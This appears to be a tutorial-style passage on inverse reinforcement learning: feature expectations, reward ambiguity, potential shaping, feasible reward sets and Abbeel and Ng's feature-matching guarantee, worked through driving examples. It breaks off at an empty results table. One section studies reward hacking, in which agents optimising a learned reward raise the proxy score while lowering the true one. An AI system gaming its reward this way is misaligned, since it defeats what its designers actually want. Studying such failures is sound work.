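# Learning reward functions from demonstrations: when the resulting policy is close to optimal

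## Rewards, policies and feature expectations

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function that would account for an agent's behaviour. It is part of the wider study of learning from demonstrations, in which a learner watches a teacher perform a task, infers the teacher's goal, and acts on that inference. Because a learner can act well after inferring the wrong reward, or badly with a reward that fits every demonstration, the main question is when its policy will be close to optimal under the teacher's actual reward. Most of the mathematical answers concern rewards that are weighted sums of observable features, such as speed or distance to the kerb.

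The alternative to learning a reward function is to write it by hand, which is hard for a task like driving. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists what a highway driver trades off: keeping a safe following distance, keeping away from the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could put numbers on these trade-offs. In their experience, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

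Seventeen years later that was still the practice. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used published reward functions for self-driving cars to compare a car that does well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate the scores, seven scored the crash higher. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a car that crashed 2000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American teenager would score higher than one that stayed parked. All eight research teams that told them how they had designed their rewards had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it by trial and error.

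Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) observed in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that it is usually easy to specify what a reward must depend on, even when nobody can describe the reward exactly, and that good demonstrations are often plentiful. Car makers, for instance, can record their customers' driving. This suggests that a person can supply the features and an algorithm can learn their weights from the demonstrations.

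### The decision problem

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain world. It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and transition probabilities T, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. ("Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't otherwise affect this chance.) It also has a start distribution D, which gives the probability of beginning in each state, a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now.

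A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected discounted reward is

R(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ],

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through and E averages over chance, both in the world and in the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher R(π). It is near-optimal, or ε-optimal in the usage of Syed and colleagues, if its performance gap to an optimal policy is at most ε. The number ε means little without γ. When rewards never exceed 1, the total can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so a gap of 1 is serious in the first case and minor in the second.

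Judging a learner by this gap, the difference in value under the true reward, avoids problems with other measures. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reviews several of them. One is how closely the inferred reward resembles the true one. But doubling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the optimal policy, so two rewards can look far apart and still be equivalent, while two others can agree almost everywhere and lead to quite different behaviour. Another is the number of states in which teacher and learner choose differently, but one state may decide the whole task. For example, a driver who copies the teacher everywhere except at red lights would score very well. The difference in value can't be computed without knowing the true reward, so guarantees proved in advance are useful.

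### From features to feature expectations

A feature map φ describes each state by k numbers. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, five features recorded which lane the car was in (counting off-road left and off-road right as lanes) and ten more recorded the distance to the nearest car in that lane. The reward is linear if there are weights w* such that

R(s) = ⟨w*, φ(s)⟩ = w*₁φ₁(s) + … + w*ₖφₖ(s).

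The sign of a weight shows whether the teacher wants more or less of that feature, and its size shows how much the feature matters relative to the others. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, fix the length of w* at 1. Any non-zero reward can be rescaled this way, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change how policies rank, but it does set the units in which ε is measured.

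Now put the linear reward into the definition of R(π):

R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ⟨w*, φ(sₜ)⟩ ] = ⟨w*, E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]⟩ = ⟨w*, μ(π)⟩.

The middle step moves w* outside the sum and the expectation, which is valid because w* is constant and both operations are linear. The remaining vector, μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ], contains the feature expectations of π, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent follows π. The same derivation works for features that depend on both state and action.

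Almost everything that follows depends on the identity R(π) = ⟨w*, μ(π)⟩. It separates what the teacher wants, represented by w*, from what a policy brings about, represented by μ(π). A learner that knows the environment can compute μ(π) for any policy without knowing w*. Two policies with the same k feature expectations also have the same reward for any weights, however complicated the policies are.

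Suppose, for example, that a car starts in the right lane, which has features (1, 0). The driver can stay there, move to the middle lane, with features (0, 1), or pull on to the hard shoulder, with features (0, 0). Once the car leaves the right lane, it stays in its new position. Let γ = 0.9. A driver who stays in the right lane forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 of the first feature and none of the second, so μ = (10, 0). A driver who moves to the middle lane at once collects 1 of the first feature, from the starting moment, and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 of the second, so μ = (1, 9). Suppose the teacher's weights are w* = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1.

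| Policy | Feature expectations μ(π) | Expected reward ⟨w*, μ(π)⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the right lane | (10, 0) | 6.0 |
| Move to the middle lane at once | (1, 9) | 7.8 |
| Pull on to the hard shoulder at once | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

Moving to the middle lane is optimal. Staying in the right lane has a performance gap of 1.8, so it is near-optimal for a tolerance of ε = 2.

### The shape of what is possible

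The feature expectations μ(π) of a policy are a point in k-dimensional space, and μ(Π) is the set of points that policies can reach. Choosing at random between two policies gives a point on the line segment between theirs. Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin once, before setting off, to decide whether to stay in the right lane for good or move over at once. The feature expectations are the average of the two policies', (5.5, 4.5), and the reward is 6.9, halfway between 6.0 and 7.8. In general, choosing π₁ at the start with probability λ and π₂ otherwise gives λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂).

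The coin toss is not strictly a policy in the sense above, because the driver has to remember how it fell. Syed and colleagues proved that this never matters: for every such mixture there is an ordinary policy, looking only at the current state, with the same value. The recipe is to add up how often the mixture takes each action in each state, discounted, and to choose actions in those proportions. In the toy case the mixture stays in the right lane with discounted frequency 5 and leaves it with discounted frequency 0.5, so the equivalent policy stays with probability 10/11 at every step. (Tossing the fair coin afresh at every step is a different policy. The car soon leaves the right lane, and the feature expectations come to about (1.8, 8.2).)

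These discounted frequencies, one for each state-action pair, make up the policy's occupancy measure. In a finite problem, the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this polytope as the convex hull of the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. There are finitely many of these policies, and a lemma in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states that each one's occupancy measure is a corner of the polytope. Feature expectations are weighted sums of occupancies, so μ(Π) is a linear image of the polytope and is itself a convex polytope. It can be much simpler than the original. For example, twenty states with three actions each allow about 3.5 billion deterministic policies,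 but with two features, their feature expectations all lie in one polygon. In the toy case, the polygon is a triangle with corners (10, 0), (1, 9) and (1, 0).

The best policy can be found by sliding a line at right angles to w* across the polygon in the direction of w*. The last point the line touches has the highest reward. With w* = (0.6, 0.8), that is the corner (1, 9). If the weights are swapped to (0.8, 0.6), it is the corner (10, 0), with a reward of 8.0 compared with 6.2 for (1, 9). With equal weights, the line last touches the whole edge between those corners, and every policy along that edge is optimal. Some optimal policy is always at a corner, and Karwowski and colleagues point out that finding one amounts to a linear programme, a routine kind of optimisation. A corner also stays optimal for a range of directions of w*, which is one reason inferred rewards are ambiguous.

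Haug and colleagues define the polytope's diameter, diam μ(Π), as the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. When w* has length 1, the difference in reward between two policies cannot exceed the distance between their feature expectations, so no learner's performance gap can exceed the diameter. In the triangle, the diameter is the distance from (10, 0) to (1, 9), about 12.7. The true worst gap is only 7.2, between the middle lane and the hard shoulder, because the triangle's longest side is nearly perpendicular to w* and most of its length makes no difference to the reward. For features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng bound the diameter by √k/(1 − γ), which is 14.1 here. This bound grows slowly with the number of features, k, but quickly as γ approaches 1.

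### What a learner might be trying to do

In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* posed inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Arora and Doshi define it a little more loosely, as determining the reward that best explains a teacher's policy or a set of recorded trajectories, given a Markov decision process with the reward missing. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and learns the behaviour.

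A learner can imitate a teacher without recovering a reward, by learning which action the teacher took in each recorded state. This is called behaviour cloning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from a teacher's routes. A robot that copies actions learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has no guidance at junctions the teacher never visited. Small mistakes also compound, since each one can take the robot further from the recorded states. A robot that has inferred that the teacher likes roads with high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets it has never seen.

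To match feature expectations, the learner looks for a policy whose μ(π) is close to the teacher's. The identity then guarantees a similar reward, whatever w* is. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) presents this as one way of making "similar behaviour" precise. The learner's actions can differ from the teacher's. For example, the driver who tosses a coin before setting off and the driver who stays with probability 10/11 at each step behave differently but earn the same reward. The learner also doesn't need to find the right reward function. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guesses reward functions as it runs, and its guarantee holds even if none of them is correct.

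Feature matching is the natural place to start on the question of near-optimality, but it depends on several assumptions. The learner has to know the features the teacher cares about. Haug and colleagues doubt that this holds in many applications. For example, a human driver may judge a road by high-level features of the scene, while the car has distance sensors and cameras. The true reward also has to be linear in those features. Giving every state-action pair its own feature always makes this true, as Abbeel and Ng note, but then, as Syed and colleagues put it, the learner starts out knowing essentially nothing about which policies are better than others.

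The environment has to stay the same, because μ(π) depends on the transitions and the starting point as well as the policy. A driver with the same habits has different feature expectations in heavier traffic. The teacher also has to be competent. The learner's gap to the optimum is the teacher's own gap plus whatever the learner loses relative to the teacher, and perfect matching removes only the second part. Finally, there have to be enough demonstrations, because feature expectations are averages over all possible trajectories and the learner must estimate them from the ones it observes. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, it observed two minutes of driving for each style.

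## Why many rewards explain the same demonstrations

Feature matching can succeed without the true reward. The more direct plan is to recover w* and then compute the best policy for it. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, so unlimited demonstrations from a perfect teacher are not enough in general to recover w*. The problem is ill-posed, meaning that more than one reward fits the data.

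### Changes that leave the best policy alone

If every state has reward 0, every policy earns 0, so every policy is optimal. The zero reward therefore fits any demonstration, as does any other constant reward.

Potential shaping is a less obvious harmless change than scaling a reward or adding a constant to it. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes the shaped reward for a step from state s to state s′ as

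R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If Φ is bounded, discounting drives the final term to zero. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

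The shaped reward can look very different from the original. In the driving example, give the middle lane a potential of 5 and the other two positions a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, moving into the middle lane adds a bonus of 4.5, and each step spent there adds a penalty of 0.5. This reward seems to describe a driver who likes changing lanes but mildly dislikes staying in the middle one. But if the driver stays there indefinitely, the penalties have a present value of 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, which exactly cancels the bonus.

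Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. If a change to the transition rewards preserves optimal policies whatever the environment and original reward, it must be potential shaping, up to positive scaling and an added constant. A learner that watches a teacher in only one environment faces more ambiguity, because many other changes also preserve optimal policies there.

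Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features, with weight vector w, rules out most shaped rewards, because a shaping term is seldom such a sum. Many choices of w still explain the same demonstrations, including the zero vector, any positive multiple of a w that explains them, and vectors pointing in a range of directions.

### Ng and Russell's condition

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the states are finite in number, and call the teacher's action in each state a₁. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, Pₐ the matrix under another action a, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The teacher's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

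(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every entry.

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the standard test for optimality, that no single departure from the policy increases the expected discounted reward. Let V list the expected discounted reward from each state under the teacher's policy. Then V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The reward for the current state is the same whichever action the teacher takes, so only the next state matters, and the test becomes P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives the condition.

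Each entry is one linear inequality, so the consistent rewards form a flat-sided cone with its tip at zero. For the driver who moves to the middle lane at once, the inequalities hold exactly when the reward in the middle lane is at least as high as the rewards in the right lane and on the hard shoulder. The demonstration contains no information about how the reward in the right lane compares with the reward on the shoulder.

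To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell proposed a heuristic that picks the one that most clearly separates the teacher's policy from the alternatives. In each state, the learner measures the margin by which the teacher's action is better than the next best one, and it chooses the reward that maximises the sum of these margins. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), this method needs a cap on the rewards, because scaling them up would otherwise increase the margins without limit, and a penalty on their total size, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. The resulting problem is a linear programme.

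The heuristic only breaks ties between rewards that explain the same demonstrations, and its choice can imply preferences that the true reward doesn't. With rewards capped between −1 and 1 and a small penalty, it assigns −1 to the driver's right lane, 1 to the middle lane and 0 to the hard shoulder, while the true rewards are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. A learner that plans with the heuristic's rewards still correctly moves to the middle lane. But if roadworks closed that lane, the learner would pull on to the shoulder and earn a total true reward of 0.6, instead of the 6.0 it would earn by staying in the right lane.

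### What each choice rules out

For linear rewards, the same geometry applies to the weights w. If the teacher chooses an option with features x when one with features y was available, then ⟨w, x − y⟩ ≥ 0. This inequality restricts w to one side of a line through zero (or a plane, with more features). When the teacher chooses between whole policies, each policy's μ(π) replaces x or y.

Suppose a teacher makes a single decision among three options with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and picks the third. Preferring it to the first means 0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂ ≥ w₁, or w₂ ≥ (2/3)w₁. Preferring it to the second means w₂ ≤ (3/2)w₁. Together these inequalities rule out negative weights. The weights that remain are the zero vector and a cone in which w₂/w₁ lies between 2/3 and 3/2.

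If the true weights are again (0.6, 0.8), the three options are worth 0.6, 0.8 and 0.84. The table gives the loss when a learner acts on other weights that fit the demonstration, assuming it breaks any tie in the worst way.

| Learner's weights | Options it ranks first | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | all three | 0.24 |
| (3, 2), on one edge of the cone | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) | 0.24 |
| (2, 3), on the other edge | (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) | 0.04 |
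| (1, 1), inside the cone | (0.6, 0.6) | 0 |

Weights on the edge of the cone can be as bad as no information. Strictly inside the cone, the learner picks the teacher's option and loses nothing, however wrong its weights are. The margin heuristic does well here because it selects equal weights, which lie in the middle of the cone. Ambiguity inside the cone causes losses only when the options or the environment change.

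Sometimes no useful weights fit the demonstrations. Add a fourth option with features (0, 0), and replace the third by (0.4, 0.4). The third option now lies inside the triangle formed by the others, so it is not the furthest point in any direction. If the teacher still picks it, the only consistent weight vector is zero. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove a version for sequences of decisions. If, at every stage, no flat boundary can separate the features of the teacher's actions from those of the actions the teacher passed over, the zero reward is the only linear reward that fits. Such a result suggests that the teacher erred or that a feature is missing.

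### What knowing the weights would buy

Recovering w* approximately would settle the question of near-optimality. Suppose the learner's weights ŵ satisfy ‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ δ. Let π* be optimal for w* and π̂ optimal for ŵ. The learner's gap to the optimum is

⟨w*, μ(π*) − μ(π̂)⟩ = ⟨w* − ŵ, μ(π*) − μ(π̂)⟩ + ⟨ŵ, μ(π*) − μ(π̂)⟩.

The last term cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy for ŵ. The term before it is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore

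R(π*) − R(π̂) ≤ δ · ‖μ(π*) − μ(π̂)‖ ≤ δ · diam μ(Π).

The first of these bounds can be nearly exact. Rescaled to length 1, the edge weight (3, 2) becomes (0.83, 0.55), which is 0.338 away from w*. A learner using this weight may choose an option that is 0.72 away from the teacher's in feature space, so the bound is 0.243, and the actual loss is 0.24. The zero vector is at distance 1 from any w* of length 1, so its bound equals the diameter, which no learner's loss can exceed.

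The required precision is very high in long problems. With the 15 features of Abbeel and Ng's simulator and γ = 0.99, their bound on the diameter is about 387. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 from this bound would require δ below 0.0026, which is an error of about 0.15 degrees in the direction of w*.

Demonstrations seldom come close to this. The driver's move to the middle lane is consistent with every direction where w₂ ≥ w₁ and w₂ ≥ 0, a cone of 135 degrees. The cone includes (−1, 0), the weights of someone who hates the right lane and cares about nothing else, which is 1.79 away from w*. Watching the driver make the same choice a thousand times yields the same two inequalities, so the learner can come to know exactly what the teacher does without narrowing the cone. The cone narrows only if the teacher faces new choices whose dividing lines pass through it.

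Some demonstrations can reveal more about the reward. If a teacher known to be optimal tossed a coin to choose between the two lanes, the teacher must value them equally, so w₁ = w₂. Cao and colleagues study teachers who randomise in a known way, so that the frequency of each action indicates how much better it is. They show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can then determine the reward up to a constant. Without such information, the learner can give up on δ and match feature expectations instead.

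### Keeping every consistent reward

A learner can also decline to choose. In 2021 Metelli and colleagues proposed that it should recover the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the teacher's policy optimal. Write V(π; r) for the expected total reward of policy π when the reward function is r, and π_E for the teacher's policy. The feasible set is

{ r : V(π_E; r) = max over π of V(π; r) }.

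In the three-option case this is the cone, edges and zero vector included.

The set of feasible rewards is simple to define but takes many samples to learn. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that the number of samples needed grows with the number of states even in a linear Markov decision process, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. Their proof uses a problem with only one feature. A driver meets one of |S| traffic situations and either keeps the lane, for a reward of θ between −1 and 1, or leaves it, for a reward of 0. If the driver keeps the lane in every situation, the feasible values of θ run from 0 to 1. If the driver leaves it in just one situation, that choice rules out positive values of θ and the other choices rule out negative ones, so only θ = 0 is feasible. A learner that has not seen the driver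 in some situation can't tell which set is right. Any reliably accurate algorithm therefore needs at least |S| observations of the driver.

The linear structure doesn't help because it constrains the environment and the reward but not what the teacher does in unseen states. This obstacle disappears if the learner knows the teacher's policy in every state, and Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm for that case whose sample count does not depend on the number of states. A practical difficulty would remain, because infinitely many rewards explain the demonstrations and no program can list them all.

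But the counterexample turns on a very small mistake. Suppose θ = 1, there are a million equally likely situations, and the driver leaves the lane in one of them. The feasible set excludes this reward, yet judged by it, the driver's policy falls short of the optimum by one millionth. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how far the teacher falls short:

C(r) = max over π of V(π; r) − V(π_E; r).

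The (non)compatibility C of a reward r with the demonstrations is the difference between the highest expected return possible under r and the expected return of the demonstrated behavior. The feasible set contains the rewards for which C is zero. Suppose a person can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and takes the muffin. If a reward function assigns 1 to the cake, 0 to the soup and 0.99 to the muffin, then C = 0.01. If it assigns 0 to the muffin instead, then C = 1. Both reward functions are outside the feasible set, even though the first clearly describes the person's tastes better.

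Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates C(r) for a candidate reward r by using the demonstrations to estimate the teacher's average total under r, and the learner's own exploration of the environment to estimate the best achievable total under r. It accepts the candidate if the difference is below a chosen threshold. The table below shows how the number of samples sufficient to estimate C(r) within ε for every candidate at once, with failure probability p, grows, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The task lasts H steps, k is the number of features and |A| is the number of actions.

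| Environment | Teacher's trajectories | Exploratory trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states, no linear structure | (H³\|S\|\|A\|/ε²) · log(1/p) | (H³\|S\|\|A\|/ε²) · (\|S\| + log(1/p)) |
| Linear Markov decision process | (H³k/ε²) · log(1/p) | (H⁵k/ε²) · (k + log(1/p)) |

The second row doesn't depend on the number of states, so the method extends to very large problems if the linear assumption holds. Doubling the task length H multiplies the exploration needed by 32. The learner also has to be able to explore. Lazzati and colleagues show that a learner with only recordings may be unable to estimate C(r), even from infinitely many of them, because the best achievable total can depend on actions that nobody in the recordings took. In that case, they compute the best and worst values that fit the data.

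Compatibility alone doesn't guarantee a near-optimal learner, because it measures how well the teacher does under the candidate reward, while the performance gap measures how well the learner does under the teacher's reward. The zero reward has a perfect score of C = 0, and dividing any reward by ten also divides its C by ten. In the muffin example, moving the reward of 1 from the cake to the soup leaves C at 0.01, but the learner then eats soup instead of cake.

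### Choosing one policy for many rewards

A learner that keeps a set of rewards must still choose how to act. In the teacher's own environment, it can copy the teacher, whose behaviour is optimal for every reward in the feasible set. The choice becomes difficult when the teacher's behaviour is no longer available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they make this choice.

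Many methods plan with whichever consistent reward their algorithm returns. Others minimise the worst or average loss over all consistent rewards. Suppose the weights lie in the cone from the three-option case, each weight is at most 1, and the learner has only two new options, (1, 0) and (0, 0.9). A learner that plans with the weights (2/3, 1) takes the second option, and loses 0.40 if the true weights are (1, 2/3). A learner that always takes the first option loses at most 0.23. A learner that minimises its worst expected loss chooses at random, taking the first option 63 per cent of the time, which reduces that loss to 0.15.

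The cautious calculation needs a limit on the weights, because without one, scaling up the rewards makes the worst loss infinite. Lazzati and Metelli point out that nobody knows what bias a particular limit introduces. The calculation is also computationally hard in general.

Averaging is easier because the learner can plan once, using the average reward, or centroid. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over a set of rewards equals its value under the centroid. In the example, the cone is symmetric, so the centroid has equal weights and the learner always takes (1, 0).

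Averaging over rewards requires a prior, which states how likely each reward was before the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely favours some policies. In the three-option case, if the weights are drawn uniformly from that range, (0.6, 0.6) is the best option with probability 1/12, and each of the other two with probability 11/24. They construct priors under which every deterministic policy is equally likely, and derive formulas for the resulting centroids. This kind of neutrality is debatable, because it makes a driver who swerves at random junctions as likely in advance as one who drives sensibly. They intend these priors for cases in which the learner knows nothing beyond the demonstrations, and a learner that knows something about people should use that knowledge.

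### Small average error, large loss

A learned reward can be nearly right on average and still produce bad behaviour, because optimising it can lead the learner to states where the reward is too high, however rare those states were in the data. Suppose that one moment in a thousand of the recorded driving is on the hard shoulder, and that the learned reward is exact in both lanes but 1 too high on the shoulder. Its average error on the recordings is only 0.001. But pulling over at once now scores 0.6 + 9 = 9.6, more than the 7.8 for the middle lane, so a learner that optimises this reward parks on the shoulder. Its true loss is 7.2, the largest possible in this example.

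The weight-error bound avoids this problem because a small δ limits the error in every state. For rewards in general, an error of at most e in every state limits the gap to 2e/(1 − γ), but a small average error does not guarantee this limit.

Researchers can miss failures in a learned reward if they test it only on the agent trained alongside it, because that agent's behaviour helped determine where the reward became accurate. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used learned rewards to train new policies from random starting points. In experiments on small finite problems and continuous control, they found "relearning failures", in which the reward no longer led to the intended behaviour.

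Skalse, Howe and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the true one. Linear rewards rarely meet this standard. If the learned weights point in even a slightly different direction from w*, and policies can vary in every feature direction, some policy change raises the learned total and lowers the true one. For instance, if the learned weights are equal and the true weights are (0.6, 0.8), gaining 1 unit of the first feature and losing 0.9 of the second raises the learned total but lowers the true total by 0.12. Both rewards may have the same best policy, as they do inside the cone, but if the learner stops before reaching it, its last improvement in the learned total may not have raised the true one.

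*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proposes comparing rewards directly, before training any policy. Its distance, EPIC, ignores scaling and potential shaping, so two rewards that differ only in these ways are at distance zero. A small distance bounds the loss from optimising one reward when the other is true. Using EPIC requires a reference reward and a choice of how to weight transitions, and the bound is weak if that choice gives little weight to the transitions an optimised policy would visit.

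## Matching the teacher's feature expectations

A learner that matches the teacher's feature expectations gets the same expected reward as the teacher, even if it never identifies the reward function. Abbeel and Ng based an algorithm on this fact in 2004, and much of the later theory refines their argument.

### The guarantee

Let μ_E be the teacher's feature expectations. The argument has four premises. The true reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner knows. The weight vector w* has length at most 1. The learner acts in the same environment as the teacher. Finally, the learner has found a policy π with ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε. The difference in true reward between the learner and the teacher is then

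|R(π) − R(π_E)| = |⟨w*, μ(π) − μ_E⟩| ≤ ‖w*‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The equality uses linearity, and the next step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound depends on w* only through its length, so it holds even if the learner knows nothing about the direction of w*. Matching feature expectations therefore requires no estimate of the weights, whereas planning with estimated weights required them to be accurate to a fraction of a degree in long problems.

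The bound also cannot be tightened without more information. Suppose the learner's feature expectations μ(π) are at distance ε from μ_E. If the teacher's weight vector has length 1 and points in the direction of μ_E − μ(π), the learner's policy is worth exactly ε less than the teacher's. The distance ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ is therefore the largest possible loss over all weight vectors of length at most 1.

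The guarantee is relative to the teacher's performance, whether good or bad. The driver who stays in the right lane in the earlier example is 1.8 short of the optimum, so a learner that matches this driver to within 0.1 can be up to 1.9 short.

### Finding a matching policy

There are far too many policies to check one by one, so Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a short list of policies that can be mixed to come close to the teacher's feature expectations.

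1. Start the list with any policy, and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the teacher beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward ⟨w, φ(s)⟩.
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

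Step 2 is the same calculation as fitting a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points by the widest possible gap. The margin t equals the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of the listed policies.

Suppose the teacher is the driver who tosses a coin before setting off, with μ_E = (5.5, 4.5), and the list starts with parking on the hard shoulder, (1, 0). The widest margin is 6.4, with equal weights on the two lanes. Both lanes are optimal for those weights, so suppose the learner adds staying in the right lane, (10, 0). The nearest mixture is then (5.5, 0), at distance 4.5, and the new weights are (0, 1), which reward only the middle lane. The learner adds moving to the middle lane, (1, 9). An even mixture of the two lanes matches the teacher exactly, so the algorithm stops. Neither of the weights it tried, (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), is the true (0.6,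 0.8), but the mixture earns 6.9, the same as the teacher.

The projection version of the algorithm avoids the support vector machine. It stores a single point, which corresponds to some mixture of the policies found so far. Each round, it uses the direction from this point to μ_E as the weights, finds the best policy for them, and moves the point along the line towards that policy's feature expectations until it is as close as possible to μ_E. In the driving example, the first two distances are again 6.4 and 4.5, but the next three are 2.0, 1.7 and 1.5, because the point zigzags between the two lanes.

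Both versions make progress for the same reason. The teacher's policy is one of those available, so the best policy for the weights w goes at least as far in the direction of w as the teacher does. Moving towards it must therefore bring the learner closer to μ_E. For features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng show that each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most √(k / (k + (1 − γ)²ε²)) while that distance is above ε. The number of rounds is at most of order

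k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

With k = 10 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the proof gives an upper bound of about 6,900 rounds, each of which requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. In practice, the algorithm has needed far fewer rounds.

When the algorithm stops, for every weight vector of length at most 1, some policy on the list earns at least the teacher's total minus ε. A person can choose one that behaves acceptably by inspecting at most k + 1 policies. Alternatively, the learner can compute and follow the mixture closest to μ_E.

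### How many demonstrations it takes

The learner has to estimate μ_E by averaging over the trajectories it observes. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy earns at least the teacher's total minus ε if the number of trajectories m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

The log here is the natural logarithm. For k = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 20/0.01 = 2,000 and the logarithm is about 6, so the bound is about 12,000 trajectories. The largest possible total here is 10, so the error is a tenth of the maximum. Halving ε would quadruple the number of trajectories. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, which is the main attraction of the result. A learner that copied actions state by state would have to see the teacher act in every state.

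The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its expected value. Half of ε covers the sampling error and the other half covers the algorithm's stopping distance. To keep the error vector shorter than ε/2, the proof requires an error below ε/(2√k) in every feature, which is the source of the factor k in front. The trajectories can be finite. At γ = 0.9, cutting each one off after 44 steps changes any feature's total by less than 0.1.

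### The gridworld and the simulated highway

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 macrocells of 16 × 16 cells. Each macrocell had its own feature, and about one in ten carried a positive reward. The agent could move in four directions, but each move had a 30 per cent chance of failing and sending it in a random direction. With γ = 0.99, the bound requires about 100,000 trajectories to come within 10 of the teacher's total, on a scale that runs to 100. In practice, the learner approached the teacher's performance after only a few trajectories.

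Methods that copied actions needed far more trajectories. One repeated the teacher's action in any cell where it had seen the teacher, and moved at random elsewhere. Two others used the same rule for choosing actions throughout each macrocell and never reached the teacher's level, because a good route requires different moves within one macrocell. The learner needed fewer trajectories when it was told which macrocells had rewards, but not how large the rewards were. These results are a little optimistic because they are for the best policy on the learner's list, and identifying that policy requires the true reward.

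In the highway simulator, the learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers picked one of the resulting policies by inspection. The table gives the percentage of time that the teacher and the learner spent in each condition.

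| Style | Colliding: teacher, learner | Middle lane: teacher, learner | Right lane: teacher, learner | Off-road right: teacher, learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
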